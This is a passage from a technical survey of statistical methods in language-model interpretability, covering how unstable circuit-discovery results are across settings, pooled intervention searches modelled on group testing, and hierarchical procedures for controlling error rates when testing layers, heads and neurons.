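Changing the settings could alter a circuit even more. For the years task in the instruction-trained Llama, one circuit had 28 edges. When the researchers used the median to combine the scores and changed the intervention, they got a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the first. For the indirect-object task, two circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge. But both were poor explanations of the model, since circuits for that task disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts.

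The 330 circuits found for the years task in GPT-2 small, under many combinations of settings, did overlap. Together they included only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A report of just those seven edges would have stronger support than a report of any single circuit.

### 15,840 versions of one search

Mahale studied one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, identifying indirect objects, but varied almost everything else. He wanted to know whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion. They would need to if companies used circuits in the technical documentation that EU law requires. Brain-imaging researchers have asked a similar question by giving many teams the same dataset.

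He varied seven choices: how to score edges, how to remove them, which altered sentences to use, the metric, the threshold, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published code, and he registered his analysis plan before the main run. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or *specifications*. In 8,279 of them (52%), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 don't represent the options evenly. Just over half use the comprehensiveness metric (roughly, the damage from removing the circuit), because almost none of the specifications using it failed, compared with 78% of those using the sufficiency metric.

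A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims. If n_c specifications out of N lead to claim c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the claims. With ten specifications, of which six point to early layers and four to late ones, 24 of the 45 pairs differ and the flip rate is 53%.

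Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. Nine different claims occurred, so the highest possible value was about 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, accounted for 41%, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, for 28%. These two claims might be compatible, although Mahale says that they contradict each other. They describe circuits of different sizes, and the few strongest edges could lie near the output while a much larger circuit that includes them lies mostly in early layers.

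He dealt with this by comparing only circuits with the same number of edges and dropping size from the claim. The flip rate fell to 27.1%. This figure is much fairer, but it averages very different cases. The table shows some of the sizes, for claims that still include the size class.

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, circuits found | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
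| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 5,000 edges or more all led to the same claim. Below that size, two analysts who found circuits of equal size would have disagreed between a third and three fifths of the time.

The last column explains why the real searches looked less stable than chance when all sizes were pooled. Random circuits had a pooled flip rate of 67.7%, but a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP in the model, so it can produce only one claim. Among circuits of equal size, the searches were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so they do find something.

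Size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges. The number of circuits he reports at each size implies that about 47% of all pairs differ so much in size that they could not overlap by more than 4%, even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger. The low median is therefore weak evidence of whether the searches agree on which edges matter most.

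Standardising one choice would not have solved the problem. If all analysts had used the same metric, the flip rate would still have been 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice would not have lowered it by much more than three points. How far this applies elsewhere is unknown. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when he published in August 2026.

### Different edges, same behaviour

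Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a task that involves only copying. The model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

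The search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference to the output. In each model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. A researcher could easily conclude from this that the models process rare and common words differently.

To check whether the circuits were specialised, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly with tokens from their own band. But they improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. About nine in ten of these edges also appeared in only one of the three searches for their band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the full circuit's accuracy,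 except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable. Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits look specialised but the differences between them have little effect on what they do.

The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands got 72% of answers right on the rarer tokens, while circuits found on those tokens got about 83%. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for the rarer tokens had about 20% more edges.

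A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method could have detected one, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other it had to recall a memorised pairing. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, removing components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the network. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. A weaker or less distinct division in a language model could be harder to detect.

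The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and again found different circuits that worked about equally well across bands. One of the five models had a small advantage on the band used for the search, and this advantage remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

### Scoring edges or whole components

A circuit's score also depends on what counts as outside it. In *edge-level* scoring, only the selected edges carry their normal signals. In *source-level* scoring, a component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. Source-level scoring therefore tests a larger circuit than the one the researcher reports.

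On the edges common to all five conditions, Makou and colleagues found edge-level accuracies of 12% to 62% across the models and source-level accuracies of 51% to 99%. The largest gap, 85 percentage points, was in the largest model, where accuracy rose from about 12% at the edge level to 97% at the source level. These common edges form a deliberately incomplete circuit, so accuracy had a lot of room to improve. The full circuits already had edge-level accuracies of 80% to 97% in the four larger models and could not have gained nearly as much.

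Source-level scoring is reasonable for a claim about which attention heads matter. But if the claim names particular edges, a high source-level score could come entirely from other edges.

### Interchangeable or uncorrelated?

Mahale considered whether his circuits might also be different versions of one mechanism, and concluded that they were not. He checked which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits gave the same verdict, both right or both wrong, 60% of the time. He then calculated *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

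kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected from the circuits' accuracies alone. Mahale got 0.015 and called the circuits functionally uncorrelated.

Kappa cannot establish whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Suppose they do, each gets 95% of prompts right, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of prompts, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Kappa measures whether the circuits fail on the same prompts, which is very little evidence about how they produce correct answers.

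In the four larger models Makou and colleagues studied, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. By Mahale's standard, many of these supposedly interchangeable circuits would count as uncorrelated too.

Strangely, circuits from the same band had the lower kappa. This may be because each of the three searches for a band had its own test examples. If the researchers paired examples by their position in each set, kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did. Mahale's result could have the same problem, since his random seeds select different prompts and he does not say whether he scored all the circuits on a common set.

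| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Task | Indirect object identification | Copying a sequence |
| Search | Gradient-based scores for each edge | Removing edges one at a time (ACDC) |
| What varied | Settings and prompts | Frequency of the tokens, and prompts |
| Accuracy of circuits | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 80% to 97% in the four larger models |
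| Kappa | 0.015 | Near 0 (same band), 0.15 to 0.27 (different bands) |

The larger difference between the studies is how well their circuits work. Mahale found a circuit in 7,561 specifications, and a third of these circuits had only 10 edges. Those were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between two names. Circuits that fail at a task can't be versions of the mechanism that performs it. Makou and colleagues chose thresholds that kept most of the model's accuracy. The search method may also matter. When Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG on the copying task with the same number of edges as ACDC, the circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models.

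The two studies are therefore compatible. Repeating a careful search with the same settings can give circuits with different edges but nearly the same behaviour, and changing the settings can also give circuits that hardly work. To test whether Mahale's better circuits are interchangeable, one could compare those of equal size and high accuracy on the same prompts, removing the edges they don't share to see which matter.

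### When several circuits fit equally well

Some disagreement between searches comes from noise, which more prompts would reduce. The rest may come from *non-identifiability*, where several explanations fit all possible evidence of a given kind equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this directly in networks small enough to check every circuit.

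One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit.

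They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. One algorithm computes XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". They found 159 perfect matches in the network, some for each algorithm, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy. An intervention test therefore couldn't determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

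The 85 circuits are probably not 85 different mechanisms, because the researchers did not require circuits to be minimal, and adding a useless edge to a perfect circuit would give another perfect circuit. Still, no network in their wider experiments had just one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one match for an algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions. Large language models do many things at once, which might limit the problem, but they also have far more possible circuits.

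Language models have too many possible circuits to check them all, but finding two good ones is enough to show that the answer isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the same task and model as Mahale. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and with all other edges set to zero, each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

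This shows that a perfect score does not identify a unique circuit, but it is weaker evidence that the model has two separate mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the remaining edges included 93% of the second circuit, so the second circuit evidently couldn't replace the first in those conditions. Their search trains a circuit to perform the task in isolation, and it may have assembled one that works only when the surrounding edges are switched off.

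Smaller groups of sites can have alternatives too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three language models questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer in this example is "France". This usually made the model prefer the simpler question's answer to the correct one ("France" to "Paris"), while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. In those cases, reporting that the 12 neurons produce the change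 would be true but would wrongly suggest that all of them are needed.

Testing larger sites makes searches more repeatable but their results less specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits of attention heads and MLPs with circuits of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. The coarser circuits were highly consistent for most tasks, but removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own, so they were not specific. Neuron circuits were more specific but much less consistent. Repeated searches over large sites may therefore agree only because they keep finding parts the model uses for everything.

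Researchers can report which edges recur instead of presenting a single circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes counting how often each edge appears across a family of settings and sorting the edges into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. Both address instability, but a biased method can return the same wrong edge every time. The frequencies in *CIRCUS* also depend on which settings the researcher includes, so an edge appearing in 90% of the circuits does not mean it has a 90% probability of being real.

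A researcher cannot choose between circuits that fit equally well by collecting more data or correcting for multiple tests. Using more prompts makes the estimate of each circuit's accuracy more precise, but if the accuracies are equal, the circuits will remain tied. A correction only limits false rejections, and if two circuits both outperform nearly all random circuits of their size, rejecting the random-circuit null is correct for both. The false discovery proportion would be zero, but it would still be wrong to call either of them *the* circuit for the task.

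The effect null for a single site avoids this ambiguity, because a site's average effect has one value once the researcher has fixed the prompts, the metric and the intervention. But the claim has to specify the intervention. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model answering multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The model needed the neurons' usual activations, but these were nearly the same for every question and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

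## Testing many sites at once with pooled interventions

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every site and every pair of prompts, so even one thorough search takes many runs, and repeating it with new prompts or settings multiplies that number. A researcher can save runs by patching a group of sites together and searching within the group only if the output changes. Statisticians call this *group testing*. It can find a few active sites among thousands in a few hundred tests if the sites' effects combine in a simple way, but in neural networks they often don't.

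### Pooled blood tests

In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed group testing to screen US Army recruits for syphilis (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). A laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, none of the men has syphilis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

Suppose each pool has g members and each member is infected with probability p, independently of the others. The pooled test costs 1/g of a test per person. The pool is negative with probability (1 − p)^g, and otherwise everyone in it needs a second test. The expected number of tests per person is therefore

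1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g.

With p = 0.01 and g = 11, this is 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.20, so pooling saves four fifths of the tests. The saving shrinks as infection becomes more common. With p = 0.1, the best pool size is 4 and the expected number of tests per person rises to 0.59.

Splitting positive pools repeatedly takes even fewer tests. Suppose 20 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small are active. A researcher could divide the neurons into 20 groups of about 1,843 and test each group. If a group is positive, the researcher tests half of it. If that half is positive, the search continues there; otherwise, the active neuron must be in the other half, which doesn't need to be tested. After at most 11 halvings, one neuron remains. The researcher sets it aside and tests the rest of the group again for others.

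| Method | Most tests needed to find all 20 |
|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | 36,864 |
| Dorfman's two rounds, with pools of 43 | about 1,720 |
| Repeated halving | 260 |
| Theoretical minimum for yes-or-no tests | 243 |

Halving finds k active items among n in about k log₂(n/k) tests, plus a small multiple of k. The method needs active items to be rare. If more than about 37% of items are active, no pooling scheme that is certain to find them all can guarantee fewer tests than checking every item.

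These figures also assume that every test gives the right answer. If each test independently had a 95% chance of being right, all 12 tests leading to one neuron would be right only 54% of the time. A false negative on a large pool discards every neuron in it. A false positive is just as bad, because the search then keeps halving a group with no active neurons until it selects an inactive one by elimination.

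A large pool needs more prompts than a single site to give an equally reliable test. If the effects of 1,000 sites vary independently from prompt to prompt, the variance of their total is 1,000 times that of a single site. The pool would then need 1,000 times as many prompts to be measured as precisely as one site, and pooling would save nothing. Small average effects also add up. A thousand individually negligible sites that each contribute 0.01 logits could together shift the output by 10 logits. Dorfman did not have this problem because healthy blood only dilutes a pool.

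### Pools of neurons

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tried pooling on language models in *AtP\**. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, because patching can target a single position. By this count, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron sites on a 1,024-token prompt. Their experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

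They compared three ways of pooling:

- *Blocks* assigns sites at random to groups of fixed size, patches each group, and then patches sites individually, starting with those in the group that had the largest effect.
- *Hierarchical* puts groups inside larger groups and splits the most promising one into three at each step. If only one of 2.7 billion sites had any effect, this would find it in about 60 patches.
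- *Subsampling* patches many random sets, each including any given site with a probability of 1% or 3%. A site's estimated effect is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't.

All three rely on *additivity*, the assumption that patching a set changes the output by roughly the sum of its members' individual effects.

The main alternative was attribution patching (AtP), which doesn't pool sites. It estimates each site's effect by multiplying the change in the site's activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that site. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every site on a pair of prompts. AtP\*, a variant, misses fewer important sites.

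Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the most important sites and confirm them by exact patching, which they expect to remove false positives. The pooling methods needed fewer passes than patching sites one by one in random order, but AtP needed far fewer still. Pooling may still be useful for large sites such as whole layers, where gradient estimates are less reliable. If exact patching of those sites would take too much compute, Kramár and colleagues suggest Blocks for a single pair of prompts and Subsampling for many pairs, because each Subsampling run can use a different pair.

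In *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025) also used splitting to decide where to intervene. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to judge more accurately whether a spacecraft design met its requirements. They adjusted all the attention heads in a layer together and, if this worked well enough, split the heads in half and tested both halves. Adjusting one to three heads was enough to change the model's behaviour significantly. For this purpose, it did not matter if the search missed other heads that would have worked.

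### A limit on what the search missed

Fast estimates can miss important sites, so Kramár and colleagues used Subsampling to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect that AtP\* had missed.

1. Set aside the sites that AtP\* ranks highest, for example the top 1,024.
2. Patch many random sets of the remaining sites and record the effect of each set.
3. For each remaining site, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of those with it. Call the difference d, and calculate its standard error.
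4. Choose a threshold θ and test the null hypothesis that the site's true effect is at least θ in size. The test statistic is (θ − |d|) divided by the standard error, so the p-value is small when the estimate lies well below θ.
5. Take the largest p-value among all the sites.
6. Find the lowest θ for which this p-value is still below, say, 0.05. With 95% confidence, no remaining site has an effect larger than θ.

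This reverses the usual test, in which the null hypothesis is that an effect is small. It needs no correction for the number of sites, because the researcher can conclude that nothing large remains only if every site passes, and a site with a large effect would pass at most 5% of the time.

Testing many sites raises the limit. With a million sites that have no effect, the largest estimate would be about 5 standard errors from zero by chance, so the limit would be at least 6.6 standard errors. Halving the limit would take four times as many runs. In one test on Pythia-12B, the limit fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where AtP\* had missed no large effects, the limit kept falling as the number of runs grew.

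The 95% figure depends on the sites' effects being additive. If sites interact in pairs, Subsampling's estimate for a site is off by the site's total interaction with all the others, multiplied by the probability of including a site in a set. This is one reason to keep the sets small. The limit also covers only missed sites, not false discoveries among the reported ones.

### Opposite effects and backups

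Pooling can fail in two ways even without noise. In the example below, a positive number means that patching lowers the logit difference. The last row assumes that Subsampling includes each head with 3% probability.

| | Opposite effects | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Patch head A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Patch head B | −0.7 | 0 |
| Patch both | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Subsampling's expected estimate for A | 0.8 | 0.09 |

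In the first case the effects nearly cancel. With a threshold of 0.2 logits, a pool containing both heads looks inactive, so the search discards two heads that matter. The effects are exactly additive here, which is why Subsampling gets the right answer on average. Shuffling the pools also helps, because if a researcher divides 144 heads at random into 12 pools of 12, heads A and B share a pool only 8% of the time. But if each pool is a layer and both heads are in the same one, their effects will cancel in every repetition.

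Group-testing researchers call an item that hides active ones an *inhibitor*. Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014) designed a scheme for d active items and r inhibitors among n items in *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*. When inhibitors are no more common than active items, the number of tests grows in proportion to d log n, as it does without inhibitors. When they are much more common, it grows in proportion to (r²/d) log n. Ignoring constants, a search for 10 active items would need 100 times as many tests with 100 inhibitors as with none.

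In the second case, either head can do the job alone, so patching one changes nothing and patching both does serious damage. Suppose these heads are A and B, and the search starts with a pool that also contains C and D, which do nothing. The pool tests positive. Patching A and C together has no effect, which seems to leave B or D as the active head. Patching B alone also has no effect, so the search reports D, which has no role. Every measurement is correct, and the error comes from assuming that a positive pool must contain a head that has an effect when patched alone.

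Testing D separately would reveal the mistake, but the search would still have a positive pool with no active member. The accurate result is that the model needs A or B, which is a claim about a pair. *Complex* group testing allows for this. In it, a test is positive only if the pool contains every member of some defective set, as *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (2015) explains. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors and its potential application* (2018) covers complex sets and inhibitors.

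In *self-repair*, other parts of a model compensate for a disabled one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Even a site outside the pool can therefore hide the pool's effect. Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects AtP had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so changes in later layers must have offset most of it. Patching measures the total effect, so a site that the model can easily replace will score low even if it normally contributes a lot to the output.

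### Finding three neurons in a simulated fly

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well splitting works when the monotonicity it relies on fails. The test used a published 4,604-neuron simulation of the part of a fly's nervous system that controls walking. An earlier study had found that 148 of these neurons were enough to produce the walking rhythm. The search always kept the 145 that were input and motor neurons, so it had to find three neurons among the remaining 4,459.

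Mahdavi and colleagues' method tries to delete a large group of neurons. If the rhythm continues, the method removes the whole group after one evaluation. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again with the parts. This would be efficient if deleting more neurons could never improve the rhythm and every failed group contained a necessary neuron, but they say that neither condition holds. When two parts can each be deleted separately, the method therefore checks whether both can be deleted together, and if not, it deletes them one at a time. In small artificial systems, this extra work was never needed when effects were additive, but 73% of the checks failed in systems with a redundant pair.

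The search ran seven times in the fly model, each time with a different random seed. Five runs got down to 148 neurons in 66 to 97 evaluations, whereas trying each neuron once would take 4,459. The other two stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons. A second method, which deletes random bundles of neurons, still had 221 neurons after 400 evaluations, 73 of them unnecessary.

Only three of the five successful runs found the published three-neuron set. The other two kept a different neuron in place of one of those neurons, and their set failed a stricter test on new simulation settings, with an average loss of 0.078, above the limit of 0.05. The search allowed a loss of up to 0.35, so it could easily accept a set that the later test would reject. Pooling reduced the work by a factor of about 50, but four of the seven runs gave a result that was either much too large or not good enough. A language model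 with more redundancy could be harder to search.

### Searching for a set

If sites interact, a researcher can search for a set with a large joint effect instead of testing sites individually. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effects are additive by patching pairs of attention heads in three layers of GPT-2 small and comparing each pair's effect on gender bias with the sum of the two separate effects. The joint effect was clearly larger than the sum for some pairs and clearly smaller for others.

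They then compared three ways to choose a set of heads. The simplest method tests each head separately and takes the best ones. A greedy search adds one head at a time, retesting all the remaining heads at each step. Their own method gives each head a setting between 0 (unpatched) and 1 (fully patched), adjusts all the settings together by gradient descent, and pushes them towards 0 or 1. The table shows results for GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. The score is the relative change in the odds of an anti-stereotypical continuation.

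| Method | Score, 10% of heads | Score, 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7 |
| Best individual heads | 0.191 | 0.205 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | 0.203 | 0.233 | 2 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |

Testing heads individually did almost as well as the greedy search for small sets but worse for large ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, its score fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the set grew from 10% to 40% of the heads, so the added heads must have counteracted those already chosen.

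As with a circuit, a high joint score does not show that every member of the set contributes. The best random sets in the table got about two thirds to three quarters of the gradient method's score. Yan and colleagues had only 44 examples in this dataset, and they appear to have used the same examples to choose the heads and to score them. When they searched for neurons in GPT-2 medium on another dataset, the score reached 68 million with at most 5% of the neurons. The score is based on a ratio of probabilities, so the search had probably pushed one probability close to zero, which is very weak evidence about where the model stores gender stereotypes.

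### What pooling does to the error rate

Pooling can reduce the number of false discoveries just by testing fewer sites, but the size of the reduction depends on how many sites are active, which the researcher doesn't know. Suppose a researcher divides the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into 12 pools of 12, tests each pool at the 0.05 level, and then tests every head in the positive pools at the same level on fresh prompts. If no head is active, 0.6 pools test positive on average, and testing their heads produces about 0.4 false discoveries, compared with 7.2 from testing all the heads directly.

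Now suppose six heads are active, each in a different pool, and the tests always detect them. Their pools contain 66 inactive heads, which produce 3.3 false discoveries on average, and the other six pools add about 0.2. The researcher therefore reports between nine and ten heads on average, and more than a third of them are false, even though every test used the 0.05 level. This calculation leaves out cancellation and backups. Reusing the same prompts in both rounds would produce more false discoveries, because a pool is more likely to pass when its inactive heads happen to look active on those prompts. Pooling saves interventions but doesn't guarantee control of errors, which requires setting the thresholds for the pools and their members together, as procedures for testing on a tree do.

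## Testing procedures for sites arranged in a tree

The sites in GPT-2 small form a tree, with the whole model at the top, its 12 layers below it, and the heads or neurons at the bottom. These heads or neurons are the *leaves*, the smallest sites in the search. A layer is the *parent* of its neurons, and the neurons of one layer form a *family*. A top-down search tests a site only if its parent has passed. Statisticians have worked out how strict each test must be to keep the error rate of the whole search below a chosen limit. A site is *active* if its null hypothesis is false and *inactive* otherwise.

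### Why testing the layers first is not enough

Looking for neurons only in layers that pass a test reduces false discoveries but does not prevent them. Suppose a researcher tests each layer at the 0.05 level and then, on fresh prompts, tests every neuron in the passing layers at the same level. If nothing in the model is active, each layer has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the search reports about 92 neurons on average, instead of the 1,843 it would report if it tested every neuron without screening the layers first.

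Now suppose that 10 of the 3,072 neurons in one layer are active and that the layer correctly passes its test. The researcher then tests all 3,072 neurons, and about 153 of the 3,062 inactive ones pass by chance. Even if the search finds all 10 active neurons, 94% of the neurons it reports are inactive. A stricter layer test would not help, because this layer should pass. Its result is evidence that something in the layer matters, but doesn't show which neurons do.

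The neuron tests therefore need their own correction. Using Bonferroni within the layer would lower the threshold to 0.05/3,072, or about 0.000016. But if several layers pass, the neuron tests in each layer add a chance of error, so the researcher has to decide how to divide the permitted error among the layers.

### Dividing the error rate among the branches

Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, divided it in proportion to size. If a site contains ℓᵢ of the tree's ℓ leaves, its threshold is

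α × ℓᵢ/ℓ.

In a tree of 12 layers with 12 heads each, the threshold is α for the whole model, α/12 for a layer and α/144 for a head. If a site fails, the search does not test the sites inside it. The search reports the smallest sites that pass, so it can report a layer even if none of that layer's heads pass.

This keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER) at or below α for all levels together. If the search reports an inactive site, it must have reported the first inactive site on the path from the top of the tree to that site, because it only continues below sites that pass. These topmost inactive sites never overlap, so their shares of the leaves add up to at most 1 and their thresholds to at most α. The probability that any of them passes, and therefore the FWER, is at most α, however the p-values depend on one another.

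A single head gets the same threshold as under Bonferroni, so the procedure is no better at finding individual heads. At coarser levels, Meinshausen reports much higher power (the probability of detecting an active site). *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013) found testing groups useful when variables are too correlated for the data to separate, because a group can pass when no single member does.

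The groups can be clusters of correlated variables instead of layers, and *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes this clustering as the usual choice. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) tried hierarchical testing on simulated data with 124 variables in five correlated blocks. The procedure controlled the FWER without losing power compared with the same importance measure used alone.

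### Limiting false discoveries over the whole tree

Limiting the FWER may be too strict for a search meant to produce leads. In *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*, Yekutieli (2008) proposed a procedure for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The researcher applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at level q to the 12 layers, then separately to the heads of each layer that passed, and so on down the tree.

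The FDR of the whole search can be higher than q. Bichat, Plassais and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies*, give the bound as

1.44 × q × (discoveries + families tested) / (discoveries + 1).

Every family except the first lies below a discovery, so the number of families is at most the number of discoveries plus one. The bound for the whole tree is therefore below 2.88q, and a researcher who wants a limit of 10% can run each Benjamini-Hochberg step at about 3.5%.

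The bound for the leaves alone can be much higher, because the formula then counts only discoveries among the leaves. Suppose q is 0.05, all 12 layers pass, and the search tests 13 families but finds only three heads. The bound is 12.6% for the 15 discoveries in the whole tree and 28.8% for the three heads. Bichat and colleagues also noticed that an R package for this procedure had left out the factor of 1.44, so the bounds it reported were too low.

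The guarantee also assumes independent p-values, which is a bigger difficulty. In *Two-Stage Genome-Wide Search for Epistasis*, Goldstein, Korol and Reiner-Benaim (2014) point to simulations in which the procedure also worked under weak dependence. The dependence may not be weak in a neural network, because researchers usually test all the heads on the same prompts and the heads affect one another.

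Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, allow for dependence. They test one level at a time, with the threshold

α × (ℓᵢ/ℓ) × (mᵢ + r − 1)/mᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the number of sites in the branch, including the site itself, and r is the number of discoveries down to and including the current level. The first part is Meinshausen's threshold. The last factor raises that threshold as discoveries accumulate, and equals r for a head. Because r includes discoveries at the current level, as in the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, the researcher looks for the largest r consistent with the number of sites that pass.

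This limits the FDR of the whole tree to α if the p-values are positively dependent. A second version, with lower thresholds, works under any dependence. A third has higher thresholds and requires the p-values at each level to be independent of those at other levels, with positive dependence inside a level. On a tree of 3,261 groups of microbes, with an FDR limit of 5%, the three versions made 118, 92 and 1,156 discoveries, and Yekutieli's procedure made 230. In simulations, the third version kept the FDR below 5% even when the levels were correlated.

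Interpretability researchers can often meet the condition that levels be independent by generating new prompts for each level. They would still have to assume positive dependence among heads tested on the same prompts.

### Testing inside selected layers

Running Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% inside each layer that turned out to be interesting doesn't provide an error rate for the heads in each of those layers. Suppose there are 100 groups of features, all inactive. The procedure would report at least one feature in about 10 of them. If a researcher selects those 10 groups because they look promising and reports only their results, every reported feature is a false discovery.

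In 2014, Benjamini and Bogomolov proposed a correction in which the researcher selects some of the groups, then tests inside each selected group at q multiplied by the fraction of groups selected. A researcher who selects 3 of 12 layers would test inside each at q/4. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) explains that this keeps the expected average false discovery proportion (FDP) over the selected groups at or below q. The guarantee requires p-values in different groups to be independent, but allows positive dependence inside a group. According to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*, the researcher can select groups by testing whether all their members are inactive, or by another rule that meets a technical condition.

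*Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) extends this to any number of levels with a procedure called TreeBH. To set the level for testing a family, the researcher multiplies q by the share of sites that passed in each family above it. If every layer passes but only a quarter of the heads in one layer pass, the researcher tests anything inside those heads at level q/4.

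Many of these procedures get a layer's p-value from its heads by *Simes' rule*. For a layer with 12 heads, the rule multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the second smallest by 12/2, the third by 12/3 and so on, and takes the lowest result. The layer's null hypothesis is then that none of its heads is active. The rule is valid when the p-values are independent or positively dependent. If TreeBH uses Simes' rule throughout and the same q at every level, each site that passes has at least one child that passes, so the search never reports a layer without also reporting one of its heads.

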